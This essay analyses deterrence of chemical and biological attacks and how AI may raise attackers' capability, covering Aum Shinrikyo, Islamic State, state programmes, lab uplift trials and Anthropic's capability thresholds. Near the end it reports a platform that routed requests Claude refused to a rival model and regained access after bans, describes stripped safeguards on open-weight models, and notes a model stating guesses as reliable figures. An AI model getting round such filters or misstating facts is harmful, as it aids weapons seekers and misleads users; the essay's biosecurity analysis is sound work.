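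In May 2003 the militant Saudi cleric Nasir al-Fahd issued a religious ruling permitting the use of weapons of mass destruction against large numbers of American civilians. He argued that Muslims could repay America in kind, and cited an estimate that it had killed nearly ten million Muslims. With a figure that high, the principle of repayment sets almost no limit on an attack.

Harmouch (2025), in *Al-Qaeda and WMD Terrorism*, traces al-Qaeda's interest in weapons of mass destruction through its later publications. In a book published in 2022, two years after his death, former deputy leader Abu Muhammad al-Masri proposed using tactical nuclear weapons on American soil and declared that "no weapon is exempt". In 2023 Saif al-Adel, the group's de facto leader, wrote that only possession of such weapons could deter its enemies, and that their use would depend on what the enemy did. Harmouch,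 who runs a security consultancy, concludes that al-Qaeda's ambitions are as strong as ever.

Her evidence that al-Qaeda wanted to acquire the weapons is convincing. Her evidence on whether it would use them is less clear, since al-Adel writes about deterrence rather like the ruler of a small nuclear state and al-Masri does not. Al-Adel also recommended poisoning wells and food supplies, so his talk of deterrence is not a policy of restraint. At the least, religious scruples are not a reliable check on al-Qaeda.

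### What restrains each kind of attacker

A political movement that wants territory or a change of government has the most to lose, because it needs supporters, money and, eventually, other governments willing to deal with it. Bombs and guns are easier to obtain than biological weapons and less likely to turn the movement's own public against it, so a movement that mainly wants to gain recruits or frighten an opponent has little reason to use disease. Biological weapons become more tempting if the movement decides to wear its enemy down over many years. Al-Qaeda noted with interest in its publications how much economic damage COVID-19 had done.

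Davis and Jenkins distinguish terrorists with practical goals, who tend to return to ordinary life once they achieve them, from those who live for the struggle and change their demands to keep it going. They think the second kind usually has to be eradicated or isolated. One organisation can contain both kinds, so it is hard to say whether al-Qaeda as a whole can be deterred.

Groups that seek to annihilate an enemy have no demands that a government could meet in return for restraint. Trager and Zagorcheva warn that such a group may stay quiet while it prepares a bigger attack, so that its enemy mistakes the pause for successful deterrence. Even so, people who want to wipe out one population usually want another to survive. Davis and Jenkins proposed telling people in the Middle East that an epidemic begun in America would spread there and kill huge numbers. The idea divided their own research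 team. The message might deter some groups from using contagious diseases, but it gives them no reason to avoid weapons that do not spread from person to person.

An apocalyptic cult may lack even that concern if it expects the world to end and its own members to be saved. Outsiders can do little to change such a belief. Pressure from the state may make things worse. Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo subway when it was expecting police raids. The cult had operated openly in Japan, with property, businesses and thousands of members, so the police had many chances to intervene earlier. Against such a group, early law enforcement looks more promising than any threat.

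Lone attackers are harder to find and have no organisation for a government to threaten, and many expect to die. The damage they do has been limited mainly by the difficulty of doing more, along with a preference for simple methods. Omar Mateen, who had no training from any terrorist group, shot 49 people dead in an Orlando nightclub in 2016. The anthrax letters killed about a tenth as many despite Ivins's expertise, as CTC Sentinel points out. This preference for guns and vehicles could weaken if AI made other methods just as easy.

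Profit-seeking criminals are the easiest non-state actors to deter by punishment, because they want to be alive and free to spend their money, and mass death would hurt their business. Wilner suggests that smugglers and dealers may be the most deterrable people involved in any plot with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Deterring them would help when a plot depends on buying something from them, but would help less when an AI model can supply what the plotters lack.

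### The apocalyptic residual

None of this restrains people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves, whom the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "the apocalyptic residual". In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), he argued that human motives vary so widely that some small fraction of people would choose almost any act, however immoral or self-defeating. To show why this group matters, he imagined a world in which anyone could make a nuclear bomb from common materials. Nearly everyone would still refrain, but the few who did not would soon destroy cities.

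The small fraction of people who cannot be deterred is harmless only while few people are capable of using AI to cause a catastrophe. Suppose, for illustration, that one person in a million cannot be deterred, and that the rate is the same among those with this capability.

| People capable of a catastrophic attack | Expected number in the residual | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% |
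| 100,000 | 0.1 | about 10% |
| 10 million | 10 | over 99.9% |

In each row of the table, the people are equally malicious on average. If Amodei is right that skill and murderous intent seldom go together, the chances shown are too high for a world where only trained specialists could carry out an attack. They become more realistic as AI reduces the training an attacker needs.

Nobody knows the true fraction, but Trager and Zagorcheva offer some evidence about organisations. They judged that few groups were both completely committed and completely opposed to the state they were fighting, and that for the United States only parts of the al-Qaeda network met both conditions. Bostrom's standard is stricter, because a group can be impossible to deter without wanting to destroy civilisation.

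Airline pilots provide a rough check on the table's figure for individuals, since nearly all of them could kill a large number of people. Investigators concluded that a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately flew into the French Alps in 2015, killing all 150 people on board, and that the captain of a Mozambican airliner deliberately crashed it in 2013, killing 33. Several other cases are disputed. If there were five such crashes in 30 years, with an average of 200,000 airline pilots at work, the rate would be one per 1.2 million pilot-years. Airlines screen their pilots, which should lower the rate. But most of the pilots who crashed their planes probably wanted mainly to die, so people who want to kill as many others as possible may be much rarer. The residual could easily be ten or a hundred times smaller than the figure in the table, but it is unlikely to be zero.

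Threats of punishment don't reduce the number of people who would attack regardless. Suppose 10 million people could use AI to carry out a catastrophic attack, 1,000 of them would do so if they expected no punishment, and another 10 would do so whatever happened. Threats that deter 99% of the 1,000 would leave 20 attackers, and threats that deter all 1,000 would still leave 10. To stop those 10, a government would have to keep them from gaining the capability, find them while they prepare, or make their attacks fail.

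Bostrom's argument about the "apocalyptic residual", the small fraction of people who would destroy civilization even at great cost to themselves, applies to rulers as well as private citizens. There are only about 200 governments, so if the same fraction of rulers were like this, one would almost never be in power. But rulers are not a random sample of humanity, and one who did belong to the residual would already control an army and a state's laboratories.

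## Who has used chemical and biological weapons

Governments have killed thousands of times as many people with chemical and biological weapons as private groups have, even though some private groups are much harder to deter than most governments. The table lists the main cases since 1914. Historians disagree about many of the wartime figures, especially those for China.

| Attacker | Type | Weapon and victims | Deaths |
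|---|---|---|---|
| Both sides in the First World War | State | Poison gas, against soldiers | About 90,000 |
| Japan, 1930s to 1945 | State | Disease, against prisoners and towns in China | At least 3,000 prisoners, and tens of thousands of townspeople or more |
| Iraq, 1983–88 | State | Mustard gas and nerve agents, against Iranian troops | Perhaps 5,000 to 20,000 |
| Iraq, 1988 | State | The same, against the Kurdish town of Halabja | 3,200 to 5,000 |
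| Syria, from 2012 | State | Sarin and chlorine, against rebel-held areas | About 1,500 |
| Aum Shinrikyo, 1994–95 | Non-state | Sarin and VX, in Japanese cities | 23 |
| Sender of the anthrax letters, 2001 | Non-state | Anthrax, in the United States | 5 |
| Al-Qaeda in Iraq, 2006–07 | Non-state | Chlorine bombs | None known from the gas |
| Islamic State, 2014–17 | Non-state | Chlorine and mustard gas | At least 1 |
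| Ricin plotters, 2003–25 | Non-state | Ricin | None |

Even on low estimates, government attacks killed more than 100,000 people, while non-government attacks killed about 30. Excluding the two world wars, the ratio of deaths is still over 300 to one. The table leaves out the Nazi gas chambers, which killed well over two million people, because they were a means of genocide rather than weapons of war.

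The gap between states and non-state groups has persisted in recent decades. *Time To Fund the OPCW* (Erath, 2026) puts deaths from chemical weapons since 1993, when governments signed a treaty banning them, in the thousands. Aum Shinrikyo and the Islamic State account for a few dozen at most. In 2002, Russian forces pumped an anaesthetic gas into a Moscow theatre to rescue hostages held by Chechen gunmen. The gas killed about 125 hostages, five times as many people as Aum's nerve agents did.

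### Aum Shinrikyo

Aum Shinrikyo made the most serious non-state attempt so far to acquire biological weapons. It grew out of a yoga studio that Shoko Asahara founded in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. By 1995 it had about 10,000 members in Japan, and its followers had given it hundreds of millions of dollars. It bought a Soviet military helicopter, as well as land in Australia where it hoped to find uranium.

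Asahara first taught that his followers could avert the apocalypse, then that they alone would survive it, and finally that they should bring it about. The last change came after Aum ran for parliament in 1990 and won hardly any votes. By then members had murdered a follower who wanted to leave, a lawyer who opposed the cult, and the lawyer's wife and baby son.

*Aum Shinrikyo* (Danzig, Sageman and colleagues, 2012) reconstructed the cult's weapons work with help from insiders, some of them interviewed on death row. *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* (Bleek) drew on those interviews to explain why the cult's biological weapons failed. In 1990 members brewed enormous volumes of a liquid that they hoped contained botulinum toxin, an extremely potent poison, and sprayed it from trucks near the parliament, the Imperial Palace, Narita airport and two American naval bases. Nobody fell ill. The liquid had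 not harmed mice either, and a member who slipped into a tank of it and nearly drowned showed no symptoms.

That autumn police arrested three of Aum's leaders over a fraudulent land purchase. The cult thought a raid was coming and dismantled its weapons laboratories, although the police knew nothing about them. It did not resume biological work until 1992. The following year it sprayed what it hoped was anthrax from the roof of its building in a residential part of Tokyo. Neighbours complained about the smell and police took samples, but nobody tested them until after the subway attack two years later. The samples contained a harmless vaccine strain. Some members apparently knew the strain was harmless and hoped to make it lethal by genetic engineering, but Bleek thinks they almost certainly lacked the ability.

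The head of Aum Shinrikyo's biological programme had studied virology at doctoral level but lacked practical experience with bacteria. CNAS's *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (2011) quotes Danzig, a former US Navy secretary, as saying that people need a "hands-on feel" for growing bacteria, whereas a trained chemist can "follow the recipe". *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* (Rosenau, 2001) treats the programme's failure as evidence that biological weapons are much harder for terrorists to make than many people had assumed.

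Fear of being traced probably contributed to Aum's failure with biological weapons. The cult avoided the legitimate collections that supply bacteria to laboratories, so it may never have obtained a dangerous strain. The risk of being identified therefore hindered even a group that wanted the world to end, though by reducing its ability to make weapons rather than its willingness to use them. Asahara concluded that American warnings about bioterrorism were a trick to lure groups like his into wasting their time.

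Aum's chemical work went better. The cult nearly completed a plant at its compound near Mount Fuji that could have produced thousands of kilograms of the nerve agent sarin a year. In June 1994, members released sarin in the city of Matsumoto, near a dormitory that housed three judges hearing a lawsuit against the cult. Eight people died. Members also attacked three men with VX, another nerve agent, killing one.

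On 20 March 1995, members of Aum Shinrikyo carried plastic bags of sarin onto five trains heading for Kasumigaseki, Tokyo's government district, and pierced the bags with umbrella tips. *Other Violent Incidents*, by Japan's Ministry of Justice, gives a toll of 13 dead and more than 5,800 injured. A woman left severely disabled by the gas died in 2020, and Jiji Press's *Tokyo Sarin Attack Victims Remembered on 31st Anniversary* gives 14 dead and more than 6,000 injured. Most of the injured did not need to be admitted to hospital. A better-made weapon could have killed far more people in the crowded, enclosed underground system, so poor workmanship was a major reason for the low death toll.

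### Chlorine, mustard gas and ricin

Later groups had less scientific talent than Aum, though one of them had far more territory and money. *Islamic State Chemical Weapons* (Binder, Quigley and Tinsley, 2018), an article for the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, counts about 20 vehicle bombs that al-Qaeda in Iraq loaded with chlorine between October 2006 and June 2007. The early bombs mostly burned the gas, but the group improved, and one attack in March 2007 exposed as many as 300 civilians. The campaign ended soon afterwards, by which time American forces had killed or captured many of the people responsible. Charles Faddis, who ran the CIA's operations against the bombers, told Peter Bergen that all the deaths were from the blasts rather than the chlorine.

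Al-Qaeda in Iraq grew into the Islamic State, which by 2014 had some 30,000 fighters and taxed a population larger than New York City's. It used chlorine dozens of times. From 2015 it also made mustard gas, which burns the skin and lungs, though its gas was much less concentrated than that used by armies in the First World War. International inspectors confirmed that it fired mustard gas at the Syrian town of Marea in August 2015, very likely killing an infant (Los Angeles Times, 2017).

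American special forces captured a reputed chemical weapons expert outside Mosul in February 2016, according to SIPRI's *Chemical and biological security threats*, but the Islamic State's programme continued. *The Evolution of the Islamic State's Chemical Weapons Efforts*, another Combating Terrorism Center article, records a peak of eight attacks that April. Production apparently ended only when the group lost Mosul in July 2017. A government with the same money and territory might well have done better, but few governments have to build a weapons programme under air attack.

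Would-be poisoners have repeatedly tried to use ricin, a toxin from castor beans, but killed nobody in the plots that Bergen describes. Police in Britain arrested Kamel Bourgass, an Algerian with links to al-Qaeda, in 2003. German police stopped an Islamic State supporter in Cologne in 2018, and Indian police arrested a doctor with links to the group's Afghan branch in 2025. In 1978, however, an assassin almost certainly working for the Soviet KGB or an allied service used ricin to murder the Bulgarian dissident Georgi Markov in London.

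### What governments have done

Governments have mostly used these weapons against people who could not retaliate in kind. The Japanese army set up Unit 731 in occupied Manchuria in 1936, under the army doctor Shiro Ishii. Its staff infected prisoners with plague, anthrax and other diseases and dissected some of them alive. Japanese aircraft also spread plague over Chinese cities, including Ningbo in 1940. China had no biological weapons. The main immediate harm to Japan came from its own germs, which reportedly killed about 1,700 of its soldiers during a campaign in 1942. After the war the United States gave Ishii and his colleagues immunity from prosecution in exchange for their data, so they faced almost no punishment for attacking China.

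Japan was more careful with an enemy that could retaliate. In June 1942 President Franklin Roosevelt threatened to respond in kind if Japan continued to use poison gas against China or used it against any other ally. Japanese leaders later considered germ attacks on the American mainland but rejected them, by some accounts partly because they feared American retaliation. Similarly, Nazi Germany gassed defenceless prisoners but never used its new nerve agents against the Allied armies, which it wrongly suspected of having them too.

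Iraq shows the same contrast within a few years and under one ruler. Saddam Hussein's forces used mustard gas from 1983, and nerve agents from 1984, against Iranian troops, who had no chemical weapons when the war began. On 16 March 1988 Iraqi aircraft gassed Halabja, a Kurdish town inside Iraq. Foreign governments did little in response. Iraq still had chemical weapons during the 1991 Gulf War, and had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, but it used neither against Israel or the American-led coalition. James Baker, the US secretary of state, had warned Iraq's foreign minister that Americans would demand vengeance if Iraq used such weapons. Several Iraqi officials later said they had feared nuclear retaliation.

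The victims in Syria had no such weapons either, though in 2012 President Barack Obama had called the use of chemical weapons a red line and threatened to respond. A year later, Syrian government forces fired sarin into Ghouta, a rebel-held area outside Damascus, killing 1,429 people by the American government's count and several hundred fewer by some others. When Obama then threatened air strikes, Syria joined the chemical weapons treaty and gave up its declared stockpile. But its president, Bashar al-Assad, kept using chemical weapons (Koblentz, 2026, *Chemical Security Is National Security*). The United States launched missile strikes after two of the later attacks. Reports of new attacks became rare after 2018, but by then Assad had retaken most of the rebel territory and had less need of chemical weapons.

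The First World War fits the pattern badly. Both sides had gas from 1915 and kept using it, so the ability to retaliate in kind doesn't always deter. But gas caused only about 1% of military deaths in that war, and neither side expected it to destroy them. In the deterrence condition, C was small compared with the losses both sides were already accepting.

The Soviet Union built the largest biological weapons programme in history but is not known to have used the weapons in war. In 1972 it signed the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans developing and stockpiling such weapons. About a year later it founded Biopreparat, a weapons organisation disguised as a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The programme grew to employ tens of thousands of people, who prepared anthrax, plague and smallpox for use as weapons. The treaty had no inspectors, and Western governments understood the scale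 of the work only after senior scientists defected around the end of the Cold War.

In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat. New Paradigms Forum's *Russian Arms Control Compliance* notes that the United States concluded the outbreak came from a weapons facility, and President Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the military was responsible. The accident killed more than twice as many people as all the non-state attacks in the table combined, which shows that a government's weapons can be dangerous even if it never uses them.

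### Biological weapons programmes today

In its April compliance report, the US State Department (2025) judged that two countries, Russia and North Korea, have offensive biological weapons programmes. It said that Russia "absorbed, not dismantled" the Soviet programme and is renovating a military institute where Soviet scientists once turned viruses into weapons. It thinks North Korea has been able to make biological weapons since at least the 1960s and could deliver them covertly.

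The findings on China and Iran are more tentative. The State Department believes that China had an offensive programme from the early 1950s until at least the late 1980s, but says it cannot tell whether China ever eliminated it. Chinese military institutions also study toxins in ways that might be useful for weapons. The State Department thinks Iran could turn legitimate medical research into a weapons capability if its leaders asked, but doesn't know whether they have told anyone to keep that option open.

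All four countries belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. American assessments of other countries' weapons deserve some caution. In 2003 the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that Iraq no longer had, but it has also underestimated weapons programs, as the Soviet case shows.

### Restraint or incapacity

Governments have built and used far more chemical and biological weapons than non-state groups, which have mostly failed for lack of skill. We cannot tell from this record what will happen if AI makes the skill easier to get. AI could change a great deal if terrorists have killed few people with disease because they are unable to, but it would change little if they have not wanted to.

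The rarity of biological mass killings so far is compatible with very different levels of future risk. Suppose the expected number of successful biological mass killings in a decade is 0.1 without AI. This could be because 100 groups are willing to attempt one and each has a one-in-1,000 chance of success, or because only one group is willing and has a one-in-ten chance. If AI gave every willing group a one-in-ten chance, the expected number would rise to 10 in the first case and stay at 0.1 in the second.

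Aum's case strongly suggests that lack of ability limited the group. It attacked repeatedly, and Bleek found little sign that moral inhibitions held it back. One member does seem to have had qualms. Shortly before the sarin attack, Aum planned to release botulinum toxin at Kasumigaseki station from sprayers hidden in briefcases, but the member assigned to fill them left the toxin out. This may have saved nobody, since Aum had probably never made an effective toxin, but a large plot does depend on many people being willing to carry it out.

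The Islamic State is harder to interpret. Binder and colleagues observe that its propaganda appears never to have mentioned its chemical attacks, and infer that its leaders attached little importance to them, though they say that only secret intelligence or much better documents could confirm this. The leaders more likely lost interest because the weapons worked badly than because of moral qualms, since the group filmed itself burning a prisoner alive. If so, low ability caused their low willingness, and better tools could raise w as well as c.

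At least one group clearly showed restraint. In 1984 followers of the guru Bhagwan Shree Rajneesh contaminated salad bars in a small Oregon town with salmonella, hoping to win a local election by keeping voters at home. They made 751 people ill and killed none. They grew and spread the bacteria successfully, but their aim was electoral, so they chose a disease that rarely kills.

Harmouch argues that al-Qaeda had the ambition and even the technical ability to attack the United States with chemical or biological weapons, and that relentless pressure from intelligence services and armies prevented it. Before 2001, a Pakistani microbiologist and a former Malaysian army captain were working on anthrax for the group in Afghanistan, until the American invasion disrupted their work. In 2004, Jordanian authorities stopped a plot involving 20 tons of industrial chemicals.

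That argument is persuasive about the Afghan laboratory, which the group lost before anyone could find out whether its anthrax would work. It is less persuasive about ability in general, because the Islamic State held Mosul, a city with a large university, for three years and produced only weak mustard gas. Pressure and inability also overlap, since pressure works best when a group needs years, specialists and a building to make a weapon. If AI reduced any of those needs, the police would have less evidence to find and less time to find it.

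So the groups that tried to cause mass death seem to have killed relatively few people mainly because they lacked the ability to kill more, partly because their enemies obstructed them. The 2024 report that Hiebert quotes similarly attributes the limited success of biological attacks to the complexity of building and handling the weapons. There is much less evidence about why many other groups never tried. Some may have had scruples, while others may have expected to fail.

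### Bergen's warning and the case for simpler weapons

Bergen, a terrorism specialist at the think tank New America, devotes much of his September 2026 article in CTC Sentinel to a history of exaggerated fears. After the attacks of 2001, Vice President Dick Cheney travelled with a full biohazard suit. The Bush administration invaded Iraq partly because it feared that Saddam might give weapons of mass destruction to al-Qaeda. Colin Powell, then secretary of state, cited Bourgass's supposed poison cell when he made the case for war at the United Nations, but government scientists found no ricin in the London flat police had raided. Bergen puts the deaths in Iraq at some 200,000 civilians and 4,418 American troops, about 7,000 times the deaths from non-state attacks in the table. The war also led some of Saddam's former officials to ally with al-Qaeda members, and that alliance later made the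 chlorine bombs.

Bergen nevertheless thinks the danger is now real, because AI and synthetic biology are lowering the technical barriers that made terrorists fail in the past. He adds that many terrorists are well placed to use the new tools. He and his colleague Swati Pandey studied the education of 79 jihadists behind five major attacks on Western targets. More than half had been to university, and more than half of those had studied a scientific or technical subject. Antonia Juelich of Cambridge University interviewed 27 former members of the Nigerian group Boko Haram and found that it had already used AI to plan attacks and design explosives, with in-person training from the Islamic State. Bergen finds today's warnings more believable than the earlier ones because they come from the leaders of AI companies rather than from politicians.

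The last of these reasons is fairly weak. Company leaders know their models well, but they can also gain from making them sound powerful. The point about education also needs qualifying. Engineering was the most popular subject among the jihadists, and it does not teach anyone to grow bacteria. Aum's doctoral-level virologist could not do it either. Bergen's argument depends mainly on whether AI can supply the practical skill that Aum lacked.

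He also reports the main objection to his own view, which is that attackers like the Orlando gunman prefer simple methods. On New Year's Day 2025 an Islamic State supporter drove a truck into a crowd in New Orleans and killed 14 people. The Tokyo subway attack killed the same number, after Aum had spent millions of dollars and several years on its weapons. In March 2024 Islamic State gunmen killed more than 130 people at a concert hall near Moscow, several times as many as all the non-state chemical and biological attacks in the table combined. Attackers can practise with a gun and see whether it works, but testing a disease on people risks discovery and an early outbreak, a problem that AI advice does not remove.

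Guns and vehicles will probably remain the better choice for someone who wants to kill a few dozen people and become famous for it, however good AI becomes. But they can't kill as many people as an epidemic could. Aum Shinrikyo wanted to hasten the end of the world, and it kept trying to use biological weapons for years after its early attempts failed.

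## What AI adds to biological and chemical weapons capability

Aum Shinrikyo's biological weapons failed even though the group had money, buildings and a doctoral-level virologist. To make and use such a weapon, an attacker needs knowledge of what to do, the hands-on skill to do it, materials, equipment and a means of delivery. An attacker who lacks any one of these usually fails, so what AI adds depends on what the attacker is missing.

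AI helps most with knowledge. A model can explain a published method, suggest why an experiment went wrong and plan the next one. It helps with hands-on skill only indirectly, for example by commenting on a photograph of a cell culture, because the user still has to do the work. It can also help to plan a delivery or look for suppliers, but it cannot provide a dangerous microbe or a laboratory. An amateur usually has no relevant knowledge, skill, microbe, laboratory or delivery plan, whereas a state laboratory usually has all of these already, so AI mainly makes its staff faster and lets them try harder designs.

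### Novices in a real laboratory

In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI models help beginners do laboratory biology. In the summer of 2025, they gave 153 people, mostly undergraduates with little laboratory experience, 39 four-hour sessions in a fully equipped laboratory over eight weeks. They randomly assigned 76 to use only ordinary internet sources. The other 77 could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters turned off.

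Together, the tasks resembled building a virus from a known genetic sequence, but the virus was a harmless one used in gene therapy. Nobody taught the participants a method or showed them how the machines worked, and they had to choose their supplies from a list that included irrelevant items. The main measure was how many participants finished the three central tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus.

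Four of the 77 people with AI finished all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The estimate is imprecise because so few people finished. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two completion rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the rate by three-quarters or more than doubled it. But a tenfold increase is very hard to reconcile with the result.

AI did seem to help with parts of the work. Of the people who had it, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, against 55.3% of the others. That difference narrowly missed statistical significance, but the AI group also succeeded about six days sooner. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI raised the chance of success at a typical task 1.4-fold, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They also found that a larger share of the AI group completed the step in 21 of the 22 steps that made up the tasks.

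The models did worst when the work required exact details. They often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong supplies. People using them placed their first orders sooner, but because of these errors they were about as likely as people without AI to order the right things. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful source. Over the eight weeks, the people with AI came to find it less helpful, while the people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

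A real attacker would face obstacles that these participants did not. Hong and colleagues gave them a laboratory and materials, and they did not have to hide from the police or spread a disease. But the participants worked alone for eight weeks, whereas Aum had a team and several years. Someone who gets most of the way through a procedure might well finish it if they had more time.

Five people succeeded using only the internet, so a few beginners can evidently learn this kind of work from public sources once they have a laboratory, at least with a harmless and well-documented virus. Access to a laboratory and materials therefore looks at least as important as access to advice.

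The models in the trial are now well out of date. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) says tests clearly showed that the company's 2025 models could not give a sophisticated user meaningful help with dangerous biology, but that it can no longer rule this out for its current models. The trial is therefore better evidence about which parts of the work are hard than about how much a beginner would gain from AI today.

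### What models will tell an attacker

In July 2026 Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of the internet, published a test of 27 leading models. The test used almost 2,500 prompts, each a single question with no follow-up, according to Deutscher Präventionstag's *Extremist exploitation of AI is no longer hypothetical* (2026). Tech Against Terrorism's *AI Terrorism Blind Spot* reports that about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, complied with almost every request once somebody had removed their safety controls.

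*Guardrails Under Test*, an article for the Combating Terrorism Center on the pilot run, distinguishes what a model can explain from what its guardrails let it explain. The benchmark mainly tests the guardrails. Unlike Hong and colleagues, the researchers did not test what beginners could do with the answers. The questions also concern terrorism in general, so the one-third figure is not an estimate of how often models help with biological weapons.

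The result for open-weight models matters more for this comparison than the average does, because a private group does not need to get past a company's filters if it can download a model that is good enough. For now the most capable models are not available for download, so such a group must either accept weaker help or try to deceive a company.

Filters on a company's own models can fail too. Drawing on Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's biology filters did not run from May 2025 to April 2026 on the platforms where contractors rated its models. About 50,000 people had access, and many of the outside firms that vetted them could not have screened out even an unsophisticated attacker. These findings don't show whether any of those people wanted a weapon.

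### AI-designed viruses and tests against experts

Trained scientists can also use AI models that propose new genetic sequences and proteins. OECD's *AI Designs First Functioning Viruses Capable of Infecting Bacteria* (2025) records that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute reported the first working viruses with AI-designed genomes in September 2025. The viruses were bacteriophages, which infect only bacteria. The journal Science published the study on 6 August 2026, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Used A.I. to Design New Viruses*.

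BMJ Group's *AI used to design brand new viruses raises safety and security concerns* describes how a team used Evo models, trained on millions of microbial genomes, to generate thousands of variants of one well-studied bacteriophage, then built and tested about 300. The 2025 version of the study reported that 16 worked. Zimmer (2026) notes in the New York Times that scientists learned long ago how to build viruses from known genomes, so the advance was in the design. The new viruses were still more than 90% similar to existing ones, as Scientific American reports, and the model that designed them was not trained on viruses that infect plants or animals.

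The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (September 2026) found no published study in which AI designed a new human pathogen from start to finish and experiments confirmed that it worked. A secret weapons programme would not publish such a study, so the finding is firmer evidence about open science than about what governments can do.

In *How to Defend Against AI-Designed Viruses*, Kaelber (2026), who engineers viruses with AI, says he thinks AI tools already beat experts at certain design tasks and let moderately skilled people change how existing viruses behave. He does not think they can invent a virus from nothing, or let anyone make one without essential supplies. His example is a small biotechnology company that redesigned the coat of a harmless virus to carry treatments into the brain. Manufacturing and animal testing were probably the most expensive steps, and better design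 software does not remove that cost.

Kaelber also says that about one in a thousand proteins designed to bind to a chosen target worked in 2022, and about half did in 2025. At those rates, a small team able to test 20 designs would have had about a 2% chance of finding at least one that worked in 2022, and would have been nearly certain to find one in 2025. A state laboratory able to test 5,000 would already have had a 99% chance in 2022. The better tools therefore helped the small team much more, provided it had a laboratory. Binding to a target is far simpler than causing a pandemic, though, so the gain for weapons may not be as large.

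General-purpose models now outscore specialists on written tests as well. Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, its September 2026 model, scored 0.58 on the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of multiple-choice questions with images, while experts averaged 0.221. The company also gave the model an RNA design task that 57 leading specialists in machine learning for biology had attempted. The model's designs did better than those of at least three-quarters of them.

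A model that scores well on biology tests may not be much help in a laboratory. Hong and colleagues chose models that did well on such tests, but people who used them finished the laboratory work no more often than people who did not. Experts are better placed to benefit because they already have the hands-on skill to turn a good answer into a result.

### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic uses two capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the threshold for non-novel weapons if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain and then use a weapon with serious potential for catastrophe. It reaches the threshold for novel weapons if it can replace the scarce, world-leading experts whom a well-resourced team would otherwise need to develop one.

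The threshold for non-novel weapons mainly concerns private individuals and small groups. The threshold for novel weapons is more relevant to governments, though a rich cult could also count as a well-resourced team.

Anthropic treats its recent top models as having reached the threshold for non-novel weapons. It calls this a conservative choice, because it is hard to say with confidence whether a model has reached that threshold. In September it judged that Mythos 5.1 had not reached the threshold for novel weapons, and in November it judged the same of Mythos 5.2. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with the November decision. The public gets the same underlying model under the name Fable, with strong biology safeguards. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Anthropic invites biomedical organisations to apply for the less restricted version.

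In the tests behind the September judgement, biology experts who tried to plan attacks with Mythos 5.1 gave it a median score of 2 out of 4 for uplift, meaning that it saved an expert meaningful time and filled gaps in their knowledge of neighbouring fields. None rated it as equal to a world-leading expert. It presented guesses as reliable figures and reassured users about obstacles that were real. Users who knew enough to challenge its recommendations caught these errors more often, while others carried them into their plans. The model may therefore speed up experts' work but delay amateurs.

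Another exercise suggests that people between those two levels gain a good deal. Anthropic paired each of five biologists who had doctorates with an expert in using AI, and gave each pair 16 hours to plan the defence of a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Two of the biologists specialised in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. The specialists' plans scored only slightly higher, and the graders could not reliably tell which plans were theirs. The exercise had only five teams and tested only planning, but the model seems to have made up for most of the specialist training that the general microbiologists lacked.

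Mowshowitz quotes passages from Anthropic's report showing that Mythos 5.2 did better than earlier models in a similar exercise. Thirteen of the 16 participants in a task on bacteriophages thought they could not have finished in 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the work without it would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model. The teams worked much faster with the model, but their plans were unworkable, with none scoring above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

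Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic has not explained what result would have made it decide that Mythos 5.2 had crossed the threshold, and doubts that the method would catch a sudden jump in advance. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination* also questions how heavily the September decision depends on labour-intensive tests with human participants. These are reasonable worries about a company's judgement of its own product.

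The novel-weapons threshold can also understate the danger from states, because it compares a model with the best specialists in the world. A large government may already employ some of those specialists and want AI mainly to speed up everyone else. Anthropic concluded that the earlier Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, yet thought that without safeguards it could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors". A model can therefore give a state programme considerable help well before it reaches the threshold.

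There is less evidence on chemical weapons. Two of the chemistry experts who tested Mythos 5.1 found it comparable to a knowledgeable specialist, while a third gave it a score of zero. AI probably adds less to chemical weapons than to biological ones, because trained chemists can already follow published methods, as Aum's did. The harm from a chemical weapon also depends on how much of the chemical an attacker can make and release, which takes materials and equipment, whereas a contagious disease can spread from a small amount of pathogen.

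### Scientists who hid their use of Claude

In September 2026 Anthropic described five cases in which scientists used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. It believed it was the first private company to publish such evidence. The scientists used Claude from countries where Anthropic does not offer it, but the company did not name the countries or institutions. It did not claim that any of the scientists intended harm.

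One case had a direct military link. In May 2026 Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application on chikungunya, a mosquito-borne virus that can cause severe pain for months. The grant was for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger abilities. The application presented the researchers as civilians, but they planned to do the work at a military research institute.

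The request came through a commercial platform that disguised where its traffic came from. The platform served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with ties to civilian or military institutions. Its developers set it up to send a rival company's model any question that Claude would refuse. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator regained access within days.

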